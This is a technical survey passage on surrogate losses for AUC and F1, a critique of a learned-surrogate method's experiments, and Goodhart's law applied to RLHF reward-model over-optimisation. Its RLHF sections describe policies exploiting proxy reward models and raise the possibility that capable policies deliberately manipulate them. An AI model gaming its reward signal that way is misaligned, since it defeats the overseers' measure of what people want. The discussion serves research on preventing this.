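Some losses that do compare pairs are inconsistent. Gao and Zhou prove this for the pairwise hinge, $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Their counterexample has three equally common kinds of input. The probabilities 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6 meet its conditions, so the best scores put the three kinds in that order.

The table compares three sets of scores. The hinge column shows the loss summed over pairs from different groups, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

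| Scores of the three groups | Hinge loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.17 | 0.578 |
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 1.18 | 0.589 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.28 | 0.589 |

The hinge loss is lowest when the first two groups tie, although separating them would raise AUC. For any two groups alone, the loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1. Three scores cannot all be 1 apart, so no set of scores minimises the loss for every pair of groups. Raising the middle group's score by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.005 on pairs with the lowest group but raises it by 0.015 on pairs with the highest.

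The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, avoids the compromise. Its best gap between two groups is the difference between their log-odds, $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. In the example, the best gaps are 0.20 between the lower two groups and 0.61 between the upper two. These add up to 0.81, which is also the best gap between the outer groups, so one set of scores can give every pair its best gap.

Gao and Zhou prove that a pairwise loss is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and never increasing, with a negative slope at $m=0$. The hinge fails only because it has a corner at $m=1$. The squared hinge has no corner, and in the example it is minimised by scores of about 0, 0.10 and 0.39, which are in the right order.

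Consistency can make little practical difference. Rounding off the hinge's corner over any width makes it consistent, but if the width is very small, the rounded and sharp versions would train almost identically on a finite dataset. The plain hinge is also safe when the input fully determines the label, because the AUC lost is then at most the excess risk. For the exponential loss, the AUC lost is at most the square root of the excess risk, whether or not the input determines the label, so an excess risk of 0.01 guarantees an AUC within 0.1 of the best.

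### One threshold is enough for F1

F1 depends on the whole set of predictions, but over a large population its best classifier has a simple form. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives, $\gamma$ the share that the classifier labels positive, and $tp$ the share of true positives. Then $F_1 = 2\,tp/(\pi+\gamma)$. If the classifier also labels positive a small extra share $s$ of examples, each with probability $\eta$, the new value is

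$$\frac{2\,tp + 2\eta s}{\pi+\gamma+s}.$$

This raises F1 exactly when $2\eta$ is greater than the current F1. The best classifier therefore accepts every example whose probability is above half the best F1, which is the rule of Lipton and colleagues from the opening section. For example, suppose a population has five groups of equal size.

| Lowest probability labelled positive | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.563 |
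| 0.6 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.731 |
| 0.2 | 0.677 |
| 0.1 | 0.611 |

The best F1 is 0.731. Half of that, 0.365, lies between the last group worth including and the next one. The usual threshold of 0.5 would give an F1 of 0.714.

Two papers from 2014 turn this into a training method with a guarantee. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues show that a threshold on $\eta$ is optimal for a whole family of metrics, each a ratio of weighted sums of the four counts. For precision, the threshold is the best attainable precision. For the Jaccard index, it is $J^*/(1+J^*)$, where $J^*$ is the best attainable index. This threshold equals half the best attainable F1, so the same classifier is best for both the Jaccard index and F1.

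The plug-in method splits the data in two. It trains a model of the class probabilities on one part, for instance with cross-entropy, and uses the other to choose the threshold with the highest F1. In *On the Statistical Consistency of Plug-in Classifiers for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, Narasimhan, Vaish and Agarwal prove that the resulting F1 approaches the best possible value if the probability estimates approach the true ones and the probabilities do not pile up exactly at the best threshold. In their experiments, the method was competitive with SVMperf, which optimises such metrics directly.

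F1 is used only to choose the threshold, so it never has to be differentiated. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the examples correctly. If every score were half the true probability, the search would find a threshold half as high and the predictions would be the same.

### When the model cannot represent the best classifier

Threshold tuning cannot help when a model ranks examples in the wrong order, and a limited model may be unable to learn the right order. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) illustrates this with linear classifiers in two dimensions. The best line for a weighted version of F1 points in a clearly different direction from the line that a margin-maximising method finds. Changing the threshold cannot turn one into the other, because it shifts the line without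 rotating it.

Their solution is to change the costs of errors during training. If the best F1 in the model class is $F^*$, a model reaches it exactly when it minimises

$$F^*\cdot fp + (2-F^*)\cdot fn,$$

where $fp$ and $fn$ are the shares of false positives and false negatives. This form follows from their general theorem by substituting the formula for F1. With $F^* = 0.6$, a false alarm costs 0.6 and a missed positive costs 1.4. Unlike F1, this total is an average over examples, so a smooth surrogate can replace it in the usual way. Since nobody knows $F^*$ in advance, the training procedure has to search for it.

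Mao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the model class $\mathcal{H}$ in use, called an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound. For every model $h$ in the class,

$$R(h) - R^*_{\mathcal{H}} + M_{\mathcal{H}} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\phi(h) - R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}} + M_{\phi,\mathcal{H}}\big).$$

$R^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $R^*_{\phi,\mathcal{H}}$ are now the lowest risks within the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. Each $M$ measures how much the lowest risk increases because one model must be used for all inputs. If these terms are zero, a small excess surrogate risk guarantees a small excess true risk. If $M_{\phi,\mathcal{H}}$ is large, the bound may allow a large excess true risk even at the surrogate's exact minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) recommends using such bounds to choose between surrogates once the model class is known.

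The guarantee on F1 is weak for rare classes, because converting excess cost into a loss in F1 requires dividing by $2\,tp+fp+fn$. If 0.15% of examples are positive and the classifier labels 0.15% positive, this divisor is 0.003, so an excess cost of 0.001 can mean a loss of 0.33 in F1.

Cost-sensitive training can also still need threshold tuning. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tests both on an artificial dataset with four clusters and mostly negative examples. A cost-sensitive support vector machine had the best F1 without threshold tuning, 58.0%, and reached the optimum with it.

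*Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the guarantees to tasks where each example can have several labels, such as the objects in a photograph. There are $2^l$ possible combinations of $l$ labels, but Mohri and Zhong prove that the computation for their surrogate grows only in proportion to $l$.

### What a learned surrogate would need

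These proofs rely on the shape of a fixed loss. The output of the surrogate network in the 2019 method need not fall when a positive example's score rises, and the network's weights change throughout training, so there is no single function whose minimum a theorem could describe.

One could prove a guarantee by bounding the surrogate's error for every predictor in the model class and showing that the bound shrinks to zero as the data grow. But such a surrogate would approach the step-shaped metric and lose its gradient, so training could not find the minimum covered by the proof.

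A more promising way is to learn only within a family of losses that are all consistent. For AUC, Gao and Zhou's conditions suggest a family such as

$$\phi(m) = \sum_k w_k \ln\big(1+e^{-c_k m}\big), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\; c_k > 0,$$

with at least one positive weight. Every member is convex, differentiable and decreasing, so any fixed choice of weights is consistent. Learning the weights could then improve results on limited data without changing the limit. Gao and Zhou do not propose this, and it gives up the main attraction of a learned surrogate, because someone has to find a suitable family for each metric. The adaptive-surrogate method makes a similar trade, but its guarantee is only for a stationary point.

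### The comparison on nine datasets

Grabocka and colleagues tested the refined surrogate, the variant that starts from the universal one, on nine datasets and four metrics. They compared it with cross-entropy for the error rate, and with a pairwise ranking loss and Global Objectives for AUC. For the Jaccard index they used the Lovász-softmax, a loss designed by hand for that metric, and for F1 they used a cost-sensitive method like the one described above.

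The refined surrogate won on 8 of 9 datasets for AUC and 6 of 9 for F1. It scored 5.5 of 9 for both the error rate and the Jaccard index, counting a tie as half. If each dataset were a coin toss, a given method would win at least eight of nine about 2% of the time and at least six about 25% of the time, so only the AUC count is hard to attribute to chance.

The table gives the losses for AUC and F1, where lower is better. The AUC rival is the better of the two on each dataset. The main comparison does not include the universal surrogate, but Grabocka and colleagues report its results separately.

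| Dataset | Positives | AUC: best rival | AUC: refined | AUC: universal | F1: rival | F1: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A9A | 23.8% | 0.1019 | 0.0983 | 0.0968 | 0.3177 | 0.3134 |
| CC-Fraud | 0.15% | 0.0369 | 0.0284 | 0.0245 | 0.7652 | 0.7693 |
| Cod-RNA | 33.5% | 0.0122 | 0.0110 | 0.0107 | 0.0652 | 0.0632 |
| CoverType | 48.7% | 0.1504 | 0.1463 | 0.1450 | 0.2305 | 0.2102 |
| IJCNN | 9.5% | 0.0168 | 0.0030 | 0.0048 | 0.1959 | 0.0806 |
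| Porto-Seguro | 3.7% | 0.3814 | 0.3737 | 0.3745 | 0.8851 | 0.8867 |
| Santander | 10.0% | 0.1406 | 0.1465 | 0.1453 | 0.4990 | 0.5166 |
| Skin | 79.2% | 0.0364 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0278 | 0.0085 |
| Susy | 45.8% | 0.1508 | 0.1334 | 0.1316 | 0.2420 | 0.2289 |

The gains on IJCNN and Skin are large, and most of the others are modest. On Santander, the refined surrogate did worse on all four metrics.

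The universal surrogate ranked best of the three variants on AUC, and the refined one ranked worst. The universal surrogate also beat the best rival on the same eight datasets. It stays frozen while the predictor trains, so the paper's most convincing result does not depend on joint training. Updating the surrogate did help with F1, where the refined surrogate beat the universal one on every dataset except Skin.

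The variant that starts from random weights failed worst, with an F1 loss of 0.9970 on CC-Fraud against 0.7693 for the refined surrogate. Labelling every payment fraudulent gives the same loss, because its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi = 0.0015$ is the fraction of payments that are fraudulent. The predictor had probably learned nothing useful about F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier that cannot tell examples apart gets its highest expected F1 by labelling all of them positive, so a threshold search on such a classifier would also label every payment fraudulent.

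### Were the rivals trained equally well?

Grabocka and colleagues used one random 80/20 train/test split of each dataset and report no repeated runs or error bars. The gap between the refined and from-scratch variants gives a rough idea of the unreported variation, because the two differ only in the surrogate's initial weights. On CC-Fraud, their AUC losses are 0.0284 and 0.0209, a gap of 0.0075, which is nearly as large as the refined surrogate's lead of 0.0085 over the best rival. The CC-Fraud test set contains only about 85 frauds, so the F1 difference of 0.004 there means very little. The leads on Skin and IJCNN are far larger than any such gap.

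The training settings also differed. The competing methods ran for a million iterations at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ to ensure convergence. The surrogate method ran for 300,000 iterations at $10^{-5}$ and clipped its gradients. All the predictors had the same architecture, but Grabocka and colleagues do not report tuning the learning rate for any of the methods. A lower learning rate alone can improve the final result because it reduces noise in the last steps.

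The results on Skin, which has only three features and almost 200,000 training examples, give the clearest reason to suspect the settings. The network misclassified 4.8% of the test examples when trained with cross-entropy but 0.7% when trained on the surrogate, so it could represent a much better classifier than the one cross-entropy produced. Cross-entropy is consistent with the error rate, and with this much data one would expect it to come closer. But in a small network, the loss that is best for probabilities may not give the fewest errors, so the surrogate itself may explain some of the improvement. Running both losses at several learning rates would have separated the two explanations.

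The F1 rival won on CC-Fraud despite a further handicap. Its weight on positive examples came from six values between 0.3 and 72.9. Grabocka and colleagues state that the rivals followed the same protocol, which included batches with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Such batches already give each fraud about 666 times its natural weight relative to a legitimate payment. If the best F1 were 0.6, the correct weight on balanced batches would be about 0.0035, far below 0.3.

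### A Jaccard column that follows the error rate

The reported Jaccard and F1 values are also inconsistent with each other. For any classifier, the Jaccard index and F1 determine each other through $J = F_1/(2-F_1)$, so a good score on one requires a good score on the other.

| Dataset | Error rate | Reported Jaccard loss | Jaccard loss implied by the F1 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A9A | 0.1502 | 0.1512 | 0.477 |
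| CC-Fraud | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.870 |
| IJCNN | 0.0161 | 0.0152 | 0.149 |
| Santander | 0.0864 | 0.0863 | 0.681 |

These results are for the refined surrogate, which trained a separate predictor for each metric, so the F1 and Jaccard results would probably not correspond exactly. But a Jaccard loss of 0.0088 on CC-Fraud would require an F1 of 0.996, whereas the best F1 any method achieved there was about 0.23. The reported Jaccard losses are close to the error rates on all nine datasets.

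The most likely explanation is that the code computed accuracy, or something close to it, and labelled it the Jaccard index. If so, the 5.5 wins on Jaccard would measure the error rate a second time, against a different competing method, and the main comparison would cover three metrics instead of four.

### Half fraud in training, 0.15% in the data

The balanced batches in the 2019 method inflate F1 when positives are rare, as an earlier section showed. They can also reverse the order of two classifiers, which follows from a formula that Narasimhan and colleagues give. With recall $u$, false-positive rate $r$ and a share $\pi$ of positives,

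$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi u}{\pi + \pi u + (1-\pi)\,r}.$$

The table applies it to two classifiers. One finds 90% of frauds and raises a false alarm on 5% of legitimate payments. The other finds 60% but raises a false alarm on 0.05%.

| Recall | False-positive rate | F1 with 50% positives | F1 with 0.15% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The classifier with more false alarms scores higher on balanced batches, although its F1 on the real data is about a twelfth of the other classifier's. A surrogate that matched its fitting target perfectly would therefore lead the predictor towards the worse classifier.

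The threshold search that Grabocka and colleagues ran after training could in principle fully correct for the balanced batches. Balancing multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor, about 666, for every payment, so it changes the probabilities but keeps their order. If cross-entropy had trained the predictor well on balanced batches, raising the threshold would be enough. With a best F1 of 0.6, the right threshold is a real fraud probability of 30%, which corresponds to a score of 99.65% on balanced batches.

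A predictor trained for F1 may not rank examples in the order this repair needs. If the best F1 on balanced batches is 0.92, the optimal threshold is a balanced probability of 46%, which corresponds to a real fraud probability of only 0.13%. Payments with real probabilities of 1% and 60% are both far above that threshold, so swapping their scores would not change the balanced F1. Pu and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, which does not depend on the order of examples on the same side of the threshold. A learned surrogate is smooth and may still reward the right order, but the target it is fitted to does not require this.

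The reported error rates suggest that the threshold search did not fix the problem. On CC-Fraud, the refined surrogate and cross-entropy both misclassified 0.88% of payments, while labelling every payment legitimate would misclassify only 0.15%. On Porto-Seguro, the refined surrogate misclassified 4.49% and cross-entropy 4.46%, while labelling everything negative would misclassify 3.68%. A threshold above the highest score labels everything negative, so a full search on validation data with the natural share of positives should have done at least about as well. Balanced validation data would explain the results, but Grabocka and colleagues do not state whether theirs were balanced.

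The F1 results on CC-Fraud fit the same explanation. A classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.87% would raise more than six false alarms for every fraud it found. Its error rate would be 0.88% and its F1 loss about 0.77, close to the values reported for both metrics. A single classifier could therefore produce both results, even though the best thresholds for the error rate and for F1 should be far apart on such data.

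The refined surrogate lost on F1 on three datasets, all with at most about 10% positive examples. The mismatch between balanced training batches and imbalanced data cannot explain the whole pattern, because the competing methods also trained on balanced batches, and the surrogate had one of its largest wins on IJCNN, which is equally imbalanced. Still, the surrogates did best on AUC, which balancing does not affect.

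### Evidence from other comparisons

Later work uses learned surrogates more narrowly. Patel developed learned surrogates for edit distance and box overlap, which are both averaged over examples, but designed a surrogate by hand for recall@k. Recall@k measures how many of the relevant items in an image collection appear among the first $k$ search results, so it depends on how the whole collection is ranked.

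Patel's recall surrogate replaces the metric's sorting and counting with differentiable versions, much as soft F1 uses smoothed counts. Combined with large training batches, it achieved state-of-the-art results on several image-retrieval benchmarks, though this does not prove that a learned surrogate for recall would have done worse. Patel claims that learned surrogates save work only for metrics that are averages over examples, and suggests reusing the sorting and counting components for other metrics. Grabocka and colleagues had presented those other, non-decomposable metrics as a main reason to learn the surrogate.

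Patel's experiments also suggest that a learned surrogate can win on tasks where the simpler methods are weak. For edit distance, no known rule turns accurate probabilities into the best prediction with one extra number, as the threshold does for F1, and the usual training losses were designed for other purposes. The learned surrogate therefore faced a weaker baseline than it would have on F1 or AUC. Where the ordinary loss already suits the metric, as with classification accuracy, ReLoss gained only a fraction of a point.

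For F1 and related metrics, the newest results favour hand-made losses with guarantees. Mohri and Zhong report that their method outperforms both threshold tuning and recent smooth losses, including the one by Bénédict and colleagues, on standard benchmarks and on large datasets with few positive labels. Those datasets include MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, and the models include deep networks. Threshold tuning is consistent, but these results suggest it is not always the best choice. Neither threshold tuning nor the smooth losses are learned surrogates, so the results do not show how a learned surrogate would compare.

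## In what sense is this a proxy-objective problem?

A proxy objective is a quantity that designers optimise because they cannot directly optimise what they want. A learned surrogate fits this description, but so does the metric it approximates. A bank wants a high F1 score from its fraud detector only as a means to lose less money to fraud without blocking too many honest customers. Fitting the surrogate jointly with the predictor brings the surrogate closer to F1, but it doesn't bring F1 closer to the bank's goal.

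| Stand-in | What it stands for | Why the two can differ | Effect of joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned surrogate | True loss on training batches | Fitting errors, misleading slopes | Narrows the gap near the current predictor |
| True loss on training batches | Metric on unseen data | Overfitting, unrepresentative batches | None, or a wider gap |
| Metric on unseen data | The purpose of the system | The metric omits things that matter | None |

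The fitting objective compares the surrogate's value with the true loss on a training batch. If both are 0.10, the fit is perfect, even if the predictor's loss on new data is 0.30. More surrogate steps can't reduce that difference, because the objective doesn't use new data. A close fit can increase it, since a surrogate that closely follows the training F1 also follows its noise. The balanced batches in the 2019 experiments added a further mismatch, because they can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Judging the loss on validation data helps with overfitting, but AlignedHPO then replaced AUC with a smooth sigmoid, which is another proxy.

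The last gap can be the largest. Suppose a bank has ten frauds, nine worth 10 euros each and one worth 10,000. A classifier that catches the nine small ones with no false alarms has an F1 of $18/19 \approx 0.95$ but prevents less than 1% of the losses. A second classifier that catches only the large one, also with no false alarms, has an F1 of $2/11 \approx 0.18$ but prevents 99% of the losses. A surrogate that reproduced F1 exactly would favour the first classifier.

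### How well one metric stands in for another

If we can write the purpose as a second metric, theory can say something about the last link. Pu and colleagues study how a shortfall on one metric limits the shortfall on another. The regret of a predictor $f$ on a metric is the difference between its score and the best attainable score. For metrics $A$ and $B$, they define

$$\Psi_{A\to B}(\varepsilon) = \sup_f\,\{\text{Regret}_B(f) : \text{Regret}_A(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

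which is the worst possible regret on $B$ for a predictor that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on $A$. If $\Psi$ is small, a good score on $A$ guarantees a good score on $B$.

They compare pointwise metrics such as accuracy, pairwise metrics such as AUC, and listwise metrics such as NDCG. Pointwise metrics judge each example individually, and listwise metrics such as NDCG give most credit for relevant items near the top of a list. The table summarises the results.

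| Good score on | Accuracy | AUC | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| AUC | Stable guarantee | – | Weak guarantee |
| NDCG | Strong guarantee | Strong guarantee | – |

A high AUC is only a weak guarantee of a high NDCG. For example, a search engine might have to rank 10 relevant and 990 irrelevant pages. The first ranking puts ten irrelevant pages at the top, followed by all the relevant ones. The second puts nine relevant pages at the top, but the tenth has 100 irrelevant pages above it. Both rankings put 100 of the 9,900 pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUC of 0.99. But the NDCG is 0.55 for the first and 0.97 for the second, which matters because most people would only look at the top of the list. AUC and NDCG have the same ideal ranking, so this difference disappears only when the predictor is perfect.

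A good F1 at a fixed threshold can't guarantee a good ranking either, although Pu and colleagues don't list F1 among their examples.

Their motive was that gains on stored data commonly fail to appear once a system is in use. The bounds explain part of this, but they compare two metrics on the same data distribution, so they do not cover changes in the data after deployment. They also require a formula for the purpose, which can be hard to write. A bank could weight each fraud by its value, but it would struggle to quantify the harm from lost trust. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) examines the link between metric and purpose through real-world cases instead of bounds, and argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

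### Goodhart's law and the learned surrogate

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, which often occur together.

The regressional form comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus a random error, selecting the best proxy value also selects a favourable error. The size of the effect has a simple formula when the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show. The share of an apparent gain that is real, on average, is

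$$\frac{\text{Var(goal)}}{\text{Var(goal)}+\text{Var(error)}}.$$

Suppose the true loss varies between candidate predictors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the surrogate's error is independent of the true loss, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The true loss then accounts for 80% of the variance in the surrogate, so a predictor whose surrogate value is 0.10 below average has an expected true loss only 0.08 below average.

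This applies directly to a learned surrogate, which always has some fitting error. Gao and colleagues also regard overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy, so noise affects the second link of the chain too. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form unavoidable for any inexact proxy, but it is the mildest form. If the errors are normally distributed, a lower surrogate value still means a lower true loss on average, but the true loss falls by less than the surrogate does.

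Larger errors in the surrogate can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation of the proxy is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. F1 and AUC losses lie between 0 and 1, but a neural surrogate's output, and therefore its error, is unbounded unless its design limits it.

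The extremal form occurs when optimisation leads to a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The model may be too simple, like a low-degree polynomial that fits well only where the higher-order terms are small. Or the relationship itself may change outside the observed region, in which case even a perfect fit to the data would not help.

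Both causes apply to learned surrogates. The straight line that led the predictor past the valley in six steps was too simple to fit a staircase, and the jump it missed also lay outside the data it was fitted to. A more flexible surrogate would have solved only the first problem. It would still have missed the jump until the predictor produced outputs near it or somebody added such outputs to the training data.

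The causal form arises when someone acts on a quantity that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. This applies to the surrogate only in part, because the program calculates both the surrogate and the true loss from the same labels and scores, so changing the scores acts on a direct cause of the true loss. But the surrogate may rely on a feature of the scores that only correlates with a good F1. For example, batches in which the positives have high average scores usually have a high F1. A predictor can raise that average by moving a positive's score from 0.8 to 0.9, which doesn't change F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

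A more direct version of the causal form is to change the measurement itself, as when a teacher alters grades. Algorithm 1 prevents this because only the fitting objective changes the surrogate's parameters. This separation of the two objectives also causes much of the difficulty in joint training.

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form requires another agent with goals of its own. They illustrate it with the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Algorithm 1 contains no such agent, because the predictor is a function from inputs to scores that gradient descent changes to lower the surrogate. This can produce outputs that exploit the surrogate's errors, but the extremal form already covers them. Agents can still enter at the last link of the chain, since fraudsters may change their methods once a bank starts using a detector. A detector with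 a good F1 on last year's payments may then no longer prevent much fraud.

### A learned proxy for human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to fine-tune language models, has a similar structure. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model, or policy, so that its answers receive high predicted rewards. In the most common version, a reward model $R$ gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ as

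$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(y_1)-R(y_0)}},$$

so an advantage of 1 in reward corresponds to a preference of 73%. The reward model takes the place of the learned surrogate, the policy that of the predictor, and human judgement that of the true loss.

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in this setting in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. Collecting human labels repeatedly would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded its score under the gold model.

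They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy, which grows as the probabilities of its answers change. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ in the left-hand formula, the gold score peaks at $d=2$ and returns to its starting value at $d=4$, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

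Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. They attribute the falling part of both curves mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. They also found that $b$ decreases smoothly as the reward model gets larger, and that more training data reduces over-optimisation. Penalising the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

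Gao et al. did not expect their experiments to capture the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought it plausible that later systems would be, and that the fitted curves might then break down. In this respect, a policy can pose a different kind of problem from a classifier that outputs scores.

### Refitting the reward model between rounds

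The counterpart of updating the surrogate is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ and the constants stay the same, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Refitting therefore adds $b\,d\ln k$. A second round adds $0.69\,bd$, a third another $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth another $0.29\,bd$. The part with $a$ stays the same, so by this estimate refitting does not change the regressional loss.

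Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human judges. Each round collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such divergences however the researchers combined the data, even when they trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. More data alone therefore can't explain the improvement, so fresh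 data from the new policy must have helped.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. When a sample from all rounds was limited to the size of one round's data, it did only slightly better than the latest data alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. If a similar threshold applied here, a single round's data would have been too small, which would exaggerate the value of pooling.

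Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the latest policy, training could not recover from over-optimisation in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues partly attribute this to the policy's loss of variety, which leaves little for later rounds to improve.

Algorithm 1 also continues from its latest predictor, but it takes only three steps between surrogate updates, so the predictor has far less opportunity to go wrong in one round. It also discards old batches, though they would be easy to keep because the true loss of a stored set of labels and scores never changes. Patel and colleagues got their best results by adding random examples to the model's own outputs, which is another way to give the surrogate more varied data. Nobody in the work discussed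 here tested the 2019 method with a store of old batches.

Methods from 2026 update the reward model much more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a small reward-model update after the policy update at every training step. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general move away from training reward models separately and towards updating them jointly with the policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends such joint updates because a fixed evaluator becomes unreliable as the policy's outputs shift.

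The schedule can also depend on how training is going. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a second model writes the rubrics, or lists of criteria, for grading the policy's answers. Training switches to this model when the rewards stay saturated, and back to the policy when the rubrics stop improving. Saturated rewards are like a flat surrogate because they give the policy no signal to learn from. Algorithm 1 could use a similar rule instead of its fixed three and ten steps.

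*CoRe* (2026), a video generation method, updates its reward model five to ten times for every generator update. The gap between the average scores of generated and real videos grew during training when the reward model was fixed, but stayed near zero when both models were updated. This is weaker evidence than Wolf and colleagues' gold scores, because the scores come from the same reward model that is being updated. The paper acknowledges that a generated video can match a real video's reward without matching its quality.

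### Bilevel formulations of reward learning

Some of this work states the joint problem in bilevel form. For a policy $\theta$ and an evaluator $\phi$ in round $t$, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) writes

$$\max_\theta\; J_{\text{policy}}(\theta;\phi_t^*), \qquad \phi_t^* \in \arg\max_\phi\; J_{\text{evaluator}}(\phi;\theta_{t-1}).$$

The evaluator is fitted to answers from the previous policy, $\theta_{t-1}$, so $\phi_t^*$ does not depend on the $\theta$ being optimised at the outer level. The indirect term of the hypergradient is therefore zero by definition. Despite its bilevel form, the problem describes alternating best responses, as Algorithm 1 does.

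The paper updates the evaluator because the policy's answers become more similar in quality as the policy improves, and evaluators are less reliable when they compare similar answers. Surrogate learning has a similar problem near the end of training, when the predictor produces batches with similar true losses and the surrogate has less variation to learn from.

Other researchers keep the full dependence. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as in AlignedHPO, the outer level sets the reward and evaluates it by the best policy under that reward. The hypergradient involves second derivatives, which in reinforcement learning require either a model of the environment or a very large number of samples. The paper's method uses only first derivatives.

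*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) applies the same form to human preferences. The outer level fits the reward to preferences about the behaviour of the best policy for that reward. Changing the reward therefore changes the policy, and with it the data used to test the reward. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) cites a 2024 framework by Chakraborty and others for this view of RLHF, and notes that most existing analyses do not cover constraints on the policy.

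In one important case the two levels merge. Suppose the policy maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out, the best policy for a reward $r$ is then

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

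$$r(x,y) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\ln Z_r(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. For example, if $\lambda=1$ and two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ recovers the difference of 1. We can therefore replace the reward with an expression in the policy and fit the policy to people's preferences without a separate reward model.

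This shortcut does not work for a learned surrogate, because no formula gives the neural predictor that minimises a given surrogate. Even where the shortcut works, it removes only one proxy, since the policy still fits the recorded preferences, which may differ from what people want.

### Proxies that work only near the original policy

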